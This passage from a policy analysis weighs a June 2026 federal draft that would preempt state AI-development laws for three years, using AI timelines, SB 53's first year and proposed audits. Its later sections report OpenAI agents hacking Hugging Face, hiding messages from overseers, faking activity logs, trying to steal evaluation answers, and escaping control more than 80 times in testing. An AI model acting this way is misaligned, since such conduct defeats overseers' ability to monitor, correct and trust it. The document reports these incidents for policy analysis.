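But the federal government would be learning too. CAISI would receive audit reports as well as incident reports like those California already collects, and the Commerce Department could tighten its requirements by regulation as it learned, without a new statute. This is the best reply to the second step, though only a partial one. An agency can raise the quality of the documents a law requires, but it cannot easily add a duty the law leaves out. Bullock notes that the draft doesn't make clear what happens if an auditor finds a developer's safeguards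 inadequate, and he doubts that courts would let CAISI fill the gap on its own authority. If experience in 2028 showed that some models should not be released at all, CAISI would receive reports about them under the draft but have no clear power to block their release.

### What the block would leave to the states

The block would cover only state laws on the development of AI models, though the argument so far treats it as if it stopped states from acting at all. *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference*, a reply to Bullock, argues that he and other critics overstate the block's reach because they keep leaving out the word "model".

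A model is the set of trained numbers, and only a few companies produce frontier models. An AI system is anything built on top of a model, such as a chatbot or a tool that screens job applicants, and companies and hobbyists build enormous numbers of them. The draft expressly preserves state laws on the deployment, distribution or use of any system, product or service that incorporates a model. The essay applies this distinction to Bullock's examples. Idaho's chatbot law puts its duties on whoever offers the service, who can comply through disclosures, account settings, output filters and procedures for users in crisis. Texas's law doesn't allow the state to seek civil penalties over a system that nobody has deployed. Colorado's law mostly covers businesses that train no models. The essay concedes that the draft would reach the three frontier laws, California's rule on disclosing training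 data, and some of California's privacy regulations.

The signers of the June letter had already rejected the distinction between regulating a model's development and regulating its deployment. They argue that companies can prevent dangerous behavior only through how they train a model, and that companies' own safety documents treat filters added afterward as a weak last line of defense. A company could therefore describe almost any rule about a product's behavior as a rule about development. The signers cite AB 1064, a California bill to protect children from harmful chatbots. Its critics argued that companies would have to change how they train their models, although the bill dealt with deployment. The signers add that a company need not win such a case, because a state attorney general with a small budget may decide against years of litigation with one of the richest companies in the world.

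Judging by the text alone, the reply to Bullock is more convincing about ordinary products. Some of the letter's examples, including state rules that a self-driving car must be able to obey traffic laws, seem to be protected by the clause on laws about use. The concern about the cost of lawsuits still applies, whoever would win them.

| Kind of state action | What the June 2026 draft would do |
|---|---|
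| General laws on fraud, consumer protection and civil rights | Leave them in place |
| Rules on how companies offer or use AI products | Leave them in place, though companies could sue, claiming that a rule in effect regulates training |
| Enforcement of the new federal duties | Let state attorneys general opt in and sue developers themselves |
| Rules on how developers train models or test them before release | Block them for three years |
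| Rules on whether a model is safe enough to release | Block them for three years |

The argument from short timelines needs states to be free to make the kinds of rules in the bottom two rows. A rule on how a company contains a dangerous model during testing, or on what a model must pass before release, governs conduct before deployment, which the draft defines as development. According to *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, one of the two OpenAI models involved in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face was a more capable one that the company had not released. Under the draft, a state could not have responded with rules on containing unreleased models. The reply that states keep their other powers is therefore a strong answer to people worried about chatbots and children, but a weak one to people worried about catastrophe.

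In return, state attorneys general who opted in could seek the same penalties and court orders as the Justice Department. The signers of the letter call this a legitimate proposal. It would let states enforce the federal law, but a legislature with a better idea in 2028 would still have to wait.

### Congress can change its own law

On this view, the three-year sunset is only the latest date on which the deal would end, because the draft would not bind a later Congress. If transformative AI arrived in 2028, or looked close, Congress could lift the block on state laws or add tougher duties before then.

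A year earlier, Salib had made the reverse point. He wrote that Congress had no need to preempt state laws in advance because it could do so if states began to pass clumsy or conflicting ones. Both points are correct, but a block affects who has to act when circumstances change. Under a block, the House, the Senate and the president would have to agree before any state could respond, unless Congress could override a veto. Without one, a single state's legislature and governor could respond, and Congress could still overrule them if they got it wrong. Someone who expects to need quick responses has a reason to prefer no block.

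The strength of this argument depends on how slowly Congress acts. Weinberg points out that Congress has passed no general privacy law since the internet began, and that its few recent technology laws have been narrow reactions to particular harms. If that record continues, the power to amend a federal law would be almost useless over a three-year period. Leicht draws the opposite lesson from the same record. If Congress passes a technology law only once in a generation, advocates who turn one down may not get another in time.

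Events since 2025 have also weakened the claim that a freeze would leave nobody able to act. Salib expected a Trump administration to do nothing on AI safety, but within a year it had ordered voluntary reviews of new frontier models and forced Fable 5 off the market. The executive branch can act in days when it wants to. But advocates who refuse a federal law to protect state action have to accept that much of the federal response will be improvised like this.

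### A sunset that comes too late

People with short timelines care most about the fourth step. Someone who expects transformative AI in 2028 sees a three-year block on state laws as covering its arrival and the first years after it, while the same block sounds modest to someone who thinks of AI as an ordinary industry.

Powers restored to states in 2030 would come too late for sudden, irreversible disasters that had already happened, but they would still be useful against most slower harms. The publication of a model's weights cannot be reversed, for example, and a rule on testing before release does nothing about a model released two years earlier. Other effects of transformative AI, such as lost jobs or mass surveillance, would continue for years. States could act on many of them even during the block, since the rules would mostly concern how AI is used.

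The gap would also be somewhat longer than three years in practice, because states need time to pass a bill and companies need time to comply with it. The draft forbids states to "establish" the laws it covers as well as to enforce them, so a legislature might not be able to enact a rule in 2029 that took effect when the block ended. Preemption suspends a state law without repealing it, so SB 53 and its counterparts would presumably become enforceable again in 2030. But those laws date from 2025 and 2026, and Amodei already considers them out of date.

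Opponents also doubt that the block would end on time. The reviewer at the Canary Institute replies that expiry is the default, because whichever side likes the deal less in 2029 can let it lapse. That is true on paper, but the Internet Tax Freedom Act, the usual precedent for preemption, began in 1998 as a three-year ban, and Congress kept extending it until it made the ban permanent in 2016. The comparison is limited because a ban on taxes is about the easiest thing for a legislator to renew, whereas Knapp reports that even industry lobbyists now see AI preemption as a losing issue with voters. A renewal fight in 2029 would probably be close, so a sunset clause does not guarantee that the block would end on time.

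Very short timelines weaken this argument, just as they weaken the argument for a federal law. If transformative AI arrived in mid-2027, few states would have had time to pass new laws, so the block would have taken little from them beyond the laws they already had. The argument is strongest for someone who expects transformative AI in about two to four years, which is long enough for a determined legislature to act but soon enough that returning power to the states in 2030 would be late.

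### Who is actually counting on transformative AI

Most opponents of preemption say only that AI is moving fast, which is a weaker claim than that transformative AI will arrive within a few years. The Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium* lists Amodei's op-ed with nine other objections. Two of the nine, from Encode AI and Public Citizen, mention that harms are emerging rapidly or accelerating, but only Amodei's op-ed includes a date.

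State lawmakers have discussed pace in similarly general terms. In late 2025, when preemption came up in the annual defense bill, 280 lawmakers from 43 states signed a letter opposing it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *280 State Lawmakers Urge Opposition to AI Law Preemption in the NDAA* quotes its reference to consequential questions "in the years ahead". More than 200 lawmakers from 42 states signed a second letter, against the June 2026 draft. Chris MacKenzie's *Over 200 State Lawmakers Call on Congress to Oppose Great American AI* quotes its warnings about copyrighted training data, discrimination and privacy.

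| Opponent | What they say about AI's pace | Milestone they name | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, in June 2025 | Advancing "too head-spinningly fast" | AI that changes the world fundamentally | Possible within two years |
| Salib | Four years is an eternity | AI smarter than most human knowledge workers | Many people close to the industry expect it in well under four years |
| Bullock, on the draft as written | Risks will rise with capabilities | AI with extremely serious consequences for national security | Possible within ten years, or even two |
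| Mowshowitz | No estimate in his comments on the White House framework | Superintelligence and threats to human survival | None |
| Weinberg | Too fast for one governing body | AI that could destroy the world | None of his own, though he quotes Amodei on mass job losses in one to five years |
| Signers of the June 2026 letter | Moving fastest now, in its "most consequential years" | None | The next three years, by implication |
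| Steinhauser and Knapp, Alliance for Secure AI | Every lost day is dangerous | Catastrophic risk, loss of control | None |
| Carson, Americans for Responsible Innovation | "An era of fast-moving technology" | None | None |
| State lawmakers | Large questions in the years ahead | None | None |

The letter's phrase about the most consequential years is probably better read as emphasis. Taken literally, it is a bolder forecast than Amodei's, since it would mean that AI will matter most during a particular three-year period. The signers give no evidence for this, and most of the harms they list are already happening. A union or a children's charity can sign such a sentence without any view about when AI will be able to do most human work.

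Different things would therefore change different people's minds. Evidence that transformative AI is twenty years away would remove the main reason that someone like Amodei had for objecting to a short freeze. It would do little to persuade Carson, the state lawmakers or most of the letter's signers, who object to losing state laws on children, workers and consumers at any level of AI progress. An amendment that clearly confined the block to the three frontier laws would meet most of the broad coalition's complaints, but it would not address the worry of anyone who thinks the law that will count is the next frontier law, which no state has written yet.

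## Which forecasts each camp relied on

Dean Ball, Charlie Bullock and Dario Amodei, three of the best-known participants in the debate, have given their own estimates of when advanced AI will arrive. Their estimates do not predict their positions. Ball, who proposed a deal, gives the longest estimate, though for the most demanding milestone. Amodei gives the shortest and asks for the most before he would accept a deal. Bullock's estimate ranges from two to ten years, and he wants a federal law quickly, but not the June 2026 draft. Most of the others say that AI is moving fast but give no dates.

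### Ball's forecast and his fear of early rules

In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit, Ball put the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at more than 80%, perhaps 90%. He expected general superintelligence, a system clearly better than people at every kind of mental work, in five to ten years or a little longer. He doubted that it would be godlike, because it would still need access to the physical world, where equipment such as nuclear submarines stays in service for decades. He also thought a model was unlikely to turn on humanity by itself.

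Ball's timeline is short by most people's standards, but he concluded that governments should take only small steps for now, because nobody yet knew what form the technology would take. Someone else with the same timeline could easily conclude that states should start writing rules at once. One of his examples was continual learning, a model's ability to pick up new skills while it works. Engineers might achieve it by giving models a much larger working memory, which would change the job of governing them very little, or by having models keep updating their own weights, which would create different risks. Legislators writing a detailed statute in 2025 would have had to guess which method engineers would use.

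He worries about a wrong guess because "regulation invites path dependency," meaning that early rules steer whatever comes after them. He got into AI policy to defend open models, whose weights anyone can download, because he thought they might keep a few enormous companies from gaining too much power. Early rules could do these models real harm. But he acknowledged that open models might turn out to be a terrible idea, and he did not want a law to settle the question before anyone knew.

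Ball told interviewer Rob Wiblin that he would bet on his picture of the future in the financial markets but would not build policy on it, because he thinks 60% or 70% confidence is too little for rules that affect many people. His proposal, published in Hyperdimensional on October 2, 2025, accordingly does not rely on his forecast. It gives no date for advanced AI and defends preemption by arguing that AI is "too nascent for novel statute".

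Not knowing which rules AI will need is also a reason against a federal ban on state laws, and Ball partly conceded this. He accepted Bullock's point that preemption works best where people already agree on the right rules, and he admitted that it is hard to know what to preempt before deciding what to do. He therefore proposed limiting the block to three years and four subjects. Those limits reduce the harm from a mistake, but the proposal still relies on a guess that states can do without those powers for three years.

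The state laws he most wants to stop have little to do with catastrophe. He told 80,000 Hours that preemption mattered to him much more because of occupational protections than because of SB 53. He expects professions threatened by AI to use every power of government to defend themselves, and he cited Nevada and Illinois laws that reserve mental health services for human providers as early examples. A shorter timeline would, if anything, strengthen this part of his case, because professions would seek protection sooner.

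Ball has changed his views more in response to new models than to predicted dates. He opposed SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed, though less strongly after its sponsors amended it. About a month after the amendments, OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and Ball decided that AI would soon be superhuman at mathematics, at the very least. He had also come to understand the bill's supporters better, and the next year he supported SB 53.

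Wiblin objected that if governments wait until a risk is plain, they may have no time to build what they need to handle it, whereas rules passed a little early would give them practice. Ball replied that democratic governments are meant to react to their citizens, and that early action makes sense when a threat is well defined, as with quantum computers that could break today's encryption. He thought parts of cybersecurity and biosecurity came close to that standard.

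Events in 2026 support Wiblin on this point. In June, on The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, Ball said that models with frightening cyber abilities had arrived about when he had expected them, in late 2025 or early 2026. The administration still had to improvise. Ball said 20 people were building a governance system from scratch, 15 of them without much background in AI, and he wanted Congress involved and more decisions made in public. The podcast's notes report that he was optimistic about states as laboratories and pleased that California, New York and Illinois had converged on similar transparency rules. So he had warmed to the frontier laws, but he still objected to Illinois's ban on AI therapy, the kind of law he had set out to block.

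### Bullock's case rests on events

Bullock mentions the estimate of ten years, or possibly two, once in his July 2026 article, as the first step in his argument for building federal expertise. The rest of the article bases its urgency on events that had already happened. For months the White House had dismissed warnings about AI and national security, and had dealt with the subject mainly by trying to preempt state safety laws. After Anthropic announced Mythos, an executive order called for a voluntary program, led by the National Security Agency, to test new models' hacking ability before release. Senior officials also considered compulsory licensing like the Food and Drug Administration's. The order that took Fable 5 off the market followed.

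Bullock concludes that the federal government has begun regulating frontier AI without a statute. He thinks only Congress can give the effort proper resources and structure. This argument would hold even if AI never got much better than Mythos.

It also makes Bullock impatient with some of the draft's opponents. When the House Democrats' AI commission said that the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment", he asked which bill did. He finds all but a few of the other federal proposals inoffensive. He worries that many who rejected the draft out of hand have not understood how urgent the situation is, and he thinks doing nothing indefinitely is no longer defensible.

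Bullock himself thinks the draft would do more harm than good because he expects the states to keep strengthening their laws, while Congress might not strengthen its own. He also sees no political sense in a bill that cancels child safety laws with powerful supporters and has no child safety provisions of its own. He held the general view before anyone outside Anthropic knew about Mythos, having argued in *AI Federalism* (November 2025) that Congress could not settle the division of power over AI between Washington and the states all at once.

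Changes to the text would improve Bullock's view of the bill more than a new date would. He wants narrower preemption, a clear penalty for developers whose safeguards fail an audit, and better protection for whistleblowers. The draft protects employees who report violations of federal law, but state laws, including California's, already do that. Unlike a separate bill from Senator Chuck Grassley, the draft would not protect someone who warned the government about a serious danger that broke no law. Bullock says Trahan's office has signaled that it might fix the penalty and whistleblower provisions, and that this would significantly improve his opinion of the bill.

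### Anthropic raised its price

Amodei's forecast changed little in a year. In June 2025, *In 10 years, all bets are off* reported that he thought AI could change the world fundamentally within two years. In January 2026, according to Fortune (2026), he wrote that AI as capable as all humans would arrive within two years. In June 2026, he expected his "country of geniuses" if current trends lasted another year or two. The milestones differ a little, but the end of his forecast window moved only from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

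His terms for a deal changed much more. In 2025 he wanted a national transparency standard and accepted that it could replace state laws on the same subject. On June 10, 2026, six days after Obernolte and Trahan released their draft, Anthropic told Congress not to block state laws without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks (Reuters, *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws*, 2026).

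Anthropic (2026) defines "rigorous" in the framework it published that day. Developers would have to test their models for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that speeds up the other three. Within six months of enactment, they would also have to engage an independent evaluator, who could publish a review of the company's own risk assessment. Anthropic also recommends that a government agency or a court eventually be able to block or deter the release of a model that poses a significant risk of catastrophe, and it offers several designs for doing so.

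Anthropic would have Congress match or exceed the strongest of these measures before preempting any state law. Even then, the company would limit preemption to the functions Congress had taken over, such as testing for catastrophic risk or licensing evaluators. People could still sue under state law, obeying the federal rules would not shield a company from liability, and courts would resolve ambiguity in the states' favor. The June draft falls short of these conditions. It includes audits and incident reports but no clear way to keep a dangerous model off the market, and it would block all state laws that specifically regulate development, a much broader category than the functions Anthropic lists.

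The forecast stayed short throughout, so something else must explain the change. In the essay Anthropic released with the framework, Amodei attributes it to Mythos, which he says demonstrated a danger that had only been suspected. He expects biological risks to follow soon, and perhaps serious risks from AI acting on its own. He also says that advocates, including his company, had asked only for transparency laws, chip export controls and economic data because nothing more seemed possible. By June 2026 he saw policymakers becoming more open to action. His earlier terms therefore partly reflected his judgment of what Congress would pass.

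Another likely reason is that the states had already enacted what he asked for in 2025. Anthropic backed the transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois. A federal law that required only the same disclosures would have given the company little new and taken away the states' power to go further.

Amodei does not want to legislate on his forecast alone, either. He thinks the most powerful systems may one day, perhaps soon, resemble nuclear materials more than airplanes, and that governments might then need much stricter rules, but he would wait for the evidence before passing them. Ball and Bullock draw different lessons about preemption, but they also use demonstrated capabilities to judge when strong rules are justified.

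### Companies with similar dates

OpenAI has also published a short timeline. According to Nathan Labenz, host of The Cognitive Revolution, the company aims to have an AI system that can work as a research intern by about September 2026 and a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. These dates are close to Amodei's range, but they are company targets rather than forecasts.

Although both companies believed powerful AI was two years away, they treated preemption very differently, so that forecast evidently does not determine whether a company puts preemption or safeguards first. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) analyzed OpenAI's policy proposal from the start of June and found that it described preemption far more fully than the measurement methods, thresholds or outside assessors on which the rest of the plan depends. Policymakers would have to create most of those.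 Anthropic's framework, published eight days after OpenAI's proposal, would allow preemption only after Congress had enacted the safeguards.

The clearest evidence of agreement on pace came in late July, when 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signers wrote that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing that work if necessary. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. Amodei signed it, as did Ball, who had joined OpenAI by then and said he did not know whether or when a slowdown would be needed. The letter does not mention state laws. People who disagree about preemption could sign it together because the speed of AI progress was never their main disagreement.

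### Urgency without a date

Caleb Knapp of the Alliance for Secure AI wrote in Fortune that every lost day threatens "humanity itself", and he urged Congress not to let the dispute over preemption derail a federal law. He gave no year for the arrival of transformative AI. State lawmakers also gave no year in a June 2026 letter to Congress, posted by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). They wrote that a three-year block on state AI laws would prevent them from acting during a "rapid technological transformation", and said they were concerned about harms to children, workers, artists and consumers.

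In the coalition letter on Demand Progress's site, the signers call the next few years the most consequential that AI will ever have, but they also say that Congress can pass the draft's good provisions "whenever it likes". People who expected transformative AI by 2028 would probably not be so relaxed about when the federal safeguards arrived. The phrase makes sense for organizations that mainly want to keep the state laws they have.

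The draft's sponsors did not offer a forecast either. In a 2026 Bloomberg Government op-ed, *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, Obernolte and Trahan wrote that AI is already changing how Americans live and work, and that many people are asking whether the law can keep up.

The deadline in Anton Leicht's case for a deal is political. When he wrote that people who understand AI are "on borrowed time", he meant that uglier politics were coming. Weinberg likewise relies partly on a political prediction, that Congress will keep failing to regulate technology.

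| Who | Forecast for advanced AI | Position on the trade | Does the forecast carry the position? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | General superintelligence in five to ten years or a little longer, in 80,000 Hours | Proposed a three-year block in return for permanent disclosure duties | No. Uncertainty about AI and fear of interest-group laws carry it |
| Leicht | No date in his 2025 essays | Wants a deal, with stronger safety rules than Ball's | No. A forecast about politics carries it |
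| Bullock | Extremely serious security consequences possible within ten years, or even two, in his July 2026 article | Wants a federal law soon, but opposes the draft as written | Partly for the urgency, not for the opposition |
| Amodei, June 2025 | AI could change the world within two years, in his New York Times op-ed | Opposed a ten-year moratorium, open to a national transparency standard | Yes |
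| Anthropic, June 2026 | Powerful AI likely if current trends last another year or two, in Amodei's essay | No preemption without testing and enforcement, and then only narrowly | Partly. Demonstrated risks carry most of it |
| OpenAI | Autonomous AI researcher by March 2028, a company target, in The Cognitive Revolution | Proposed federal rules that include preemption | No sign that it does |
| Salib | Reports that many people close to the industry expect AI smarter than most knowledge workers in well under four years | Opposed the ten-year moratorium | Yes |
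| Mowshowitz | No date in his comments on the White House framework | Rejected it, but might accept one that spared state frontier laws | No |
| Weinberg | None of his own | No preemption at all | No. His view of Congress carries it |
| Alliance for Secure AI | None | Wants a federal law soon, wary of giving up state laws | No |
| Coalition signers and state lawmakers | None | Oppose the draft | No |
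| Obernolte and Trahan | None in their op-ed | Wrote the draft | No |

### Moving the date from three years to fifteen

Readers can check the last column by supposing that each person's forecast for transformative AI changed from three years away to fifteen. If the reasons they gave would still support their position, that position did not depend on the forecast.

Amodei's 2025 argument depends on transformative AI arriving soon. If it were fifteen years away, a ten-year moratorium would have ended before it arrived, and his warning about what might happen in the meantime would have lost most of its force. Salib's argument also depends on a near date, because he is skeptical of AI regulation in general and defended New York's bill partly by arguing that four years was too long to wait for a better one. Both men objected to a moratorium that offered nothing on frontier safety in return.

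Positions on the later offers would change less if transformative AI were fifteen years away. Ball would still think AI too poorly understood for detailed statutes and fear that professions would write rules to protect themselves. He might prefer a longer learning period. Leicht would still want a deal before AI became a mass political issue, though missing one would matter less to him. Mowshowitz would still object that the White House framework overrides important state laws and, as he wrote in *The Federal AI Policy Framework*, contains no transparency requirements. Weinberg, the coalition's signers and the state lawmakers never relied on a date for transformative AI.

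A fifteen-year horizon would change the tone of Bullock's position. The government could build its expertise more slowly, but the improvised response to Fable would still be a reason to legislate. He would still object to broad preemption, although losing three years of state lawmaking would matter less. Anthropic's demands would also stand. It wants testing because of what Mythos could already do, and its insistence on preserving lawsuits has nothing to do with timing. But the company could more easily tolerate a weak federal law for three years, since Congress would have time to replace it.

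This test covers only the reasons people give in public, which may not be their real ones. Ball told 80,000 Hours that when he first defended open models, he worried most about concentrated power but tended to write about innovation because that argument made sense to readers at the time. An advocate who privately expects transformative AI in 2028 might likewise talk to Congress about children and jobs. If a public letter gives no date, that is good evidence about its argument but weaker evidence about what its signers believe.

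### How the forecasts have fared

Recent experience supports the forecasts of people who expected fast progress. Amodei pointed out in June 2026 that in four years AI models had gone from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the major AI companies. He worried that the government's new willingness to act was at least a year behind the technology.

Ball's forecasting record is good so far, at least by his own account. He told The Cognitive Revolution that little about AI's technical path had surprised him, and that in his two main surprises, events moved faster than he had expected. Coding agents became more popular than he had predicted, and a sudden advance in models that simulate the physical world led him to cut his estimate of the time needed to solve dexterous robotic manipulation to about eight months. He was wrong about one company's choices, having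 expected the Chinese developer DeepSeek to stop releasing the weights of its best model by the end of March 2026.

Nobody can check Amodei's two-year forecasts yet, because the earliest runs to mid-2027. He also runs a company that gains when investors and customers expect rapid progress, which is a reason for some caution about his dates but not for dismissing them.

The shortest timelines for transformative AI usually depend on AI going beyond writing code to take over AI research, so that each model helps build a better one more quickly. In 2025 Ball expected this to happen but thought it would be slowed by a shortage of computing power lasting at least five more years. Ball also thought models were still far from being able to form a big idea and pursue it for months.

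He also doubted that the supply of better algorithms was endless and thought researchers had probably found many of the easy ones already. If so, automated research would speed up each round of improvements without removing the limits. He was much less sure what would happen once AI could do a researcher's whole job, but in June 2026 he still leaned toward expecting steady acceleration rather than a sudden jump.

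Some people inside the companies expect an intelligence explosion soon, meaning a runaway process in which AI rapidly improves AI. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, who signed the July letter, wrote in a statement quoted by Mowshowitz that many experts think one is plausible within two years. The signers as a group made a weaker claim, that it is hard to predict exactly how much automated research will speed up progress. By one estimate based on LinkedIn headcounts, they made up about 4% of the staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They include many senior researchers, but the letter doesn't show what a typical employee expects.

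Given this evidence, it would be unwise to assume that transformative AI will arrive in the next three years, or that it won't. A three-year block on state AI laws starting in January 2027 would cover every date Amodei has given and OpenAI's target for an autonomous researcher. It would end in January 2030, around the start of Ball's range.

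## What a transparency law can achieve within a few years

If transformative AI arrives during a three-year block on state laws, the federal duties that Congress enacts in return have to do some good before then. Most of these duties require disclosure. Publishing a safety document makes a model safer only if someone reads it, notices a problem, and gets the company or a government to act.

### From a published document to a safer model

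California's approach comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Newsom commissioned when he vetoed SB 1047. The report's motto was "trust but verify". Under SB 53, companies choose their own safety practices, because they hold most of the expertise, but they must disclose those practices so that others can check them.

In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment guide to putting SB 53 into practice, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue that a disclosure law gives legislators evidence for writing better rules later. AI changes so fast, they write, that legislators who act early may lock in rules that don't work, while those who wait may leave people exposed. They therefore call SB 53 a first step and expect other laws to follow.

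On this theory, the benefit arrives in five stages, and different people have to act at each one.

| Stage | Who has to act | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Developers publish their safety frameworks and model reports | Developers | About three months from signature to the start of SB 53. Under the June 2026 draft, model reports at once and frameworks within a year |
| Outsiders compare a company's conduct with its promises | Watchdogs, journalists, researchers | Days or weeks after a model's release |
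| Developers report serious incidents | Developers, then a government office | 15 days, or 24 hours when people are in imminent danger |
| Officials learn from the reports | California's emergency office, or CAISI under the draft | A year or more |
| Someone corrects the problem | The company, a prosecutor or a legislature | Whenever the company chooses; months for a lawsuit; at least one session for a new law |

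The first three stages can easily be completed within a few years, but the last two are slower and depend on governments. SB 53 has been in force for eleven months, long enough to see how each stage works in practice.

### SB 53's first eleven months

OpenAI is the best-documented case. In May it published the framework that the law requires, according to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026). The company promised to rate each new model from one to three for four dangers: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Models with higher ratings would get different safeguards.

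The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, had started checking OpenAI's conduct against its written promises even earlier. In February, Fortune reported that the group had accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that an older policy, the Preparedness Framework, required for models with high cyber risk. OpenAI answered that the group had misread the policy, but admitted that the wording was ambiguous.

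By September the Midas Project had alleged at least three violations. OpenAI had not published risk ratings for GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra under the May framework. It had assessed both models under the Preparedness Framework, which has no category for loss of control. OpenAI said it was confident it complied with SB 53, and that the May document explains how its existing practices fit the regulations.

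These are a campaign group's allegations, but they show how fast outside scrutiny can work. Nolan and Forlini's article appeared less than two weeks after OpenAI introduced Astra. Correction has been much slower. Seven months after the first complaint, OpenAI and its critics were still arguing about what the company's promises meant. The law also gives companies a reason to promise less. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, points out that developers have to follow only the rules they choose for themselves. OpenAI's detailed framework gave him something to check, which a bare one like xAI's would not.

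Published thresholds also helped in July, after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI told Fortune that one of the models, which OpenAI was using only internally, seemed to meet the company's definition of a critical cyber risk. At that level, OpenAI's policy requires certain safeguards before development can continue. Calvin could ask the company a precise question within days because it had published the definition.

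### The incident that did not count

Incident reporting has the worst record so far. According to the law firm Goodwin's (2025) summary of SB 53, stolen model weights and loss of control count as critical safety incidents only when they lead to death, injury or similar harm. An incident also counts if a model deceives its developer to escape the developer's controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

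The Hugging Face attack seemed like it might fit the deception category. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that OpenAI's agents left one another secret messages on a message board and faked parts of their activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the board, and 700 joined the attack. Yet Jonathan Snow, a deputy director in the governor's emergency office, told a state hearing on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. According to Mission Local, the law covers such behavior only outside an evaluation, and these agents were trying to steal the answers to one. The law also didn't cover incidents that Anthropic and Meta later disclosed, in which agents got into other organizations' systems.

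Outsiders cannot tell how many incidents developers have reported. The reports are exempt from public-records requests (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025), and the emergency office will publish anonymized summaries once a year, starting in 2027 (McGuireWoods, 2025). At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

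Only the attorney general can enforce the law. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the attack in August and served a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued OpenAI on November 16, about four months after the attack. Bonta accuses the company of withholding information about the full range of incidents it knows of (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, 2026).

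The caption of California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance statutes, not SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and broke its own internal policies. He also writes that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That is probably the most useful fact any government has obtained about loss of control, and it came from a prosecutor's investigation rather than an incident report under SB 53.

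The transparency law has helped outsiders ask better questions and may have given the state written promises it can cite in court. There is not yet proof that it can give officials information they would otherwise miss.

### Models that stay inside the company

People who expect transformative AI soon have a particular reason to worry about models that a company uses internally but has not released. Companies may first use their most capable systems this way, to do AI research or test other models, and a duty to publish a report at release does not cover that use.

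SB 53 covers the internal use of these models only through confidential reports. Developers must send the state government summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months, or on another schedule that the developer sets, according to Morrison Foerster (2025). Legislators removed these assessments from the public disclosures and made them confidential, according to a California State Assembly analysis, so watchdogs can't compare what a company tells the state with what it does. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* warns that the filings could become a formality unless the state's emergency services office analyzes them and shares what it learns.

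The Hugging Face attack came from such internal work. Bonta alleges that OpenAI deliberately omits or removes protections while it trains and experiments with models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has testified to Congress that many frontier companies mainly use other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or written instructions to restrain them.

In late August OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, asked California to strengthen it. *OpenAI Asks California to Strengthen SB 53* (Goryachev, 2026) reports that the company wanted developers to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation as well as after release. One expert told Fortune that tougher rules might also protect OpenAI's lead by hindering competitors. Whatever the company's motive, SB 53 does leave a gap in monitoring during training and evaluation.

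The June 2026 draft would close part of this gap. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the draft's definition of a critical safety incident does not require actual harm, and the Canary Institute's reviewer concluded that OpenAI would have had to report the attack. Developers could also use a separate confidential channel to report catastrophic risks from their own use of their models. But the draft leaves out SB 53's category for models that deceive their developers, and such deception may be the warning sign that people worried about loss of control most want to hear about.

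### What audits and money for CAISI would add

Audits would give someone outside the company a legal right to investigate. OpenAI let METR and another research group, Redwood Research, study the events around the Hugging Face attack, but it set the terms. According to Mission Local, the researchers could study only the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI acknowledged irregular activity as early as May. They also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how it had responded.

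Under the June draft, an IVO would get timely access to unredacted material, but the developer could set reasonable limits to protect trade secrets. The auditor would have to describe any limits on its work, and CAISI could order an extra audit after a serious incident.

But few auditors exist yet to do this work. When California legislators put annual audits into SB 53 in 2025, they delayed the start to give the industry time to grow, according to another California State Assembly analysis. They later dropped the requirement. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, which argues for IVOs, cites a Virginia law of April 2026 that ordered a study of the idea and a Connecticut law of May that authorized a voluntary pilot. States were still testing the model when the draft proposed making it compulsory nationwide within a year.

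CAISI's new director would have only about seven months of that year to write the rules and license auditors. The auditors would then need time to hire people who understand frontier models, many of whom work for the companies to be audited.

If the president signed the law on January 1, 2027, and everyone met every deadline, the first audits would be due by January 2028. More would be due every six months after that, with the fifth due just as the program expired. Someone who expects transformative AI in mid-2028 could count on one audit of each large developer before then, or perhaps two, while someone who expects it in late 2029 could count on four. A six-month delay in licensing would remove one of the four.

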